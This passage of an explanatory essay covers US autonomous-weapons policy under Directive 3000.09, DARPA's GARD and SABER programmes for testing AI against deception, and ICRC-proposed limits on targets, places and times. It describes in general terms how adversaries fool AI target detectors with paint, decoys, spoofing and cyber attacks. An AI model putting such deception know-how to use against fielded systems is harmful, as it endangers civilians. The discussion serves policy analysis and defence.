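No general US rule requires a human to approve each attack. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* recounts how a four-star general got this wrong in 2021. The main American policy is Directive 3000.09, which the Pentagon issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. It requires "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a human can satisfy this by assessing the situation and deciding to deploy the weapon, even if the weapon then operates autonomously.

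The Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* addresses deception by requiring enough testing to give sufficient confidence that a weapon will work as expected in realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts and uses realistic countermeasures. The 2012 version listed enemy cyber attacks among the causes of failure, as the Federation of American Scientists reported at the time, and also named jamming, spoofing and decoys. The current version also requires controls that show operators which actions are theirs and which are the system's, with clear procedures for switching functions off.

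The directive's requirements are sensible, but they do not specify how many tricks the testers must try, how skilled the people inventing them must be, or what failure rate is acceptable. Michael Horowitz, then the Pentagon official responsible for the policy, told Breaking Defense that it does not cover the early science and technology phase, which includes field experiments.

Retraining also brings delays. An older primer by the Congressional Research Service describes a rule that requires a changed system to be tested again, to ensure that it has kept its safety features and still operates as intended. This guards against a hurried update that makes the system mistake buses for targets. But it also gives the enemy's new paint more time to deceive the system, and a deployer under pressure will want to shorten the tests.

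The directive appears to be still in force in late 2026. Tan treated it as current in July, with an update pending, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a replacement by early December. But the institutions around it are changing quickly. At the end of September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command (The Korea Times, *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*, 2026). Two months later, an internal memo set near-term deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, 2026).

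Hegseth signed another memo on 28 September that speeds up approval of weapons against drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that legal reviews should take no more than 10 days once the reviewers have the information. The services may not repeat a safety review unless a material change creates new risk. An enemy's new trick does not change the weapon itself, so it is unclear whether it would justify another review.

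Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD), one of two DARPA programmes that deal directly with deception, began in 2019. It looked for defences that work against broad classes of attack instead of one attack at a time. It also produced free software that lets researchers test attacks and defences under the same conditions. Such testing matters because Zhang and colleagues could not reproduce some published attacks and suspected that the attacks' inventors had shown only their best examples.

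SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness), which DARPA announced in 2025, is closer to what the directive requires. It sets up a team that tries to defeat AI-enabled ground and air systems with physical tricks, computed patterns, cyber attacks and electronic warfare. Such a team could measure how striped paint affects a fielded detector. DARPA does not appear to have published any results, and it may never do so, because a list of tricks that work would help an enemy as much as the developers.

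### Limits on targets, places and times

All these defences can fail, so the deployer also has to consider what a deceived weapon could hit. The ICRC warns that, without new legal limits, autonomous weapons will in extreme cases use force with little restraint. Since 2021 it has recommended that states ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or that target people, and restrict all others. Under its proposal, the others would attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks or radars, and only where no civilians or civilian objects are present. Their use would be limited in duration, area and scale, and a human would be able to supervise them and switch them off in time.

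Restricting where the weapon can operate is powerful because the share of its marks that are false alarms depends heavily on the mix of traffic. The same detector can be wrong in about half of its marks where 2% of the traffic is military, but in only about 2% of them where half of it is. Developers would have to cut the detector's false-alarm rate to one forty-ninth to get the same improvement on the first road, and no technical defence described here comes close to that.

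Time matters because civilians may enter an area that is empty now. If an average of one civilian vehicle an hour enters at random, the chance that at least one arrives is $1 - e^{-1/6}$, or about 15%, within 10 minutes and over 99% within six hours. Limiting the number of attacks helps when many weapons share a flaw. If a deployer launches 100 drones at once, one trick can mislead them all, but if he sends ten first and checks what they hit, he may lose only those ten.

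The enemy can exploit these limits too. Once he learns that autonomous weapons stay away from villages, he has a reason to park his launchers in one, and he only needs to place his decoys inside the permitted area. The limits also rule out targets that armies badly want to attack, such as the supply trucks that Ukraine sends the Hornet to find, which are hard to tell from commercial trucks on a shared road. A deployer who accepted the ICRC's recommendations could still attack supply trucks, but a person would have to choose each one.

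A rule against sending autonomous weapons where civilians live would have prevented the strike on Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Better recognition of propane tanks might or might not have kept the drone away from the apartment building.
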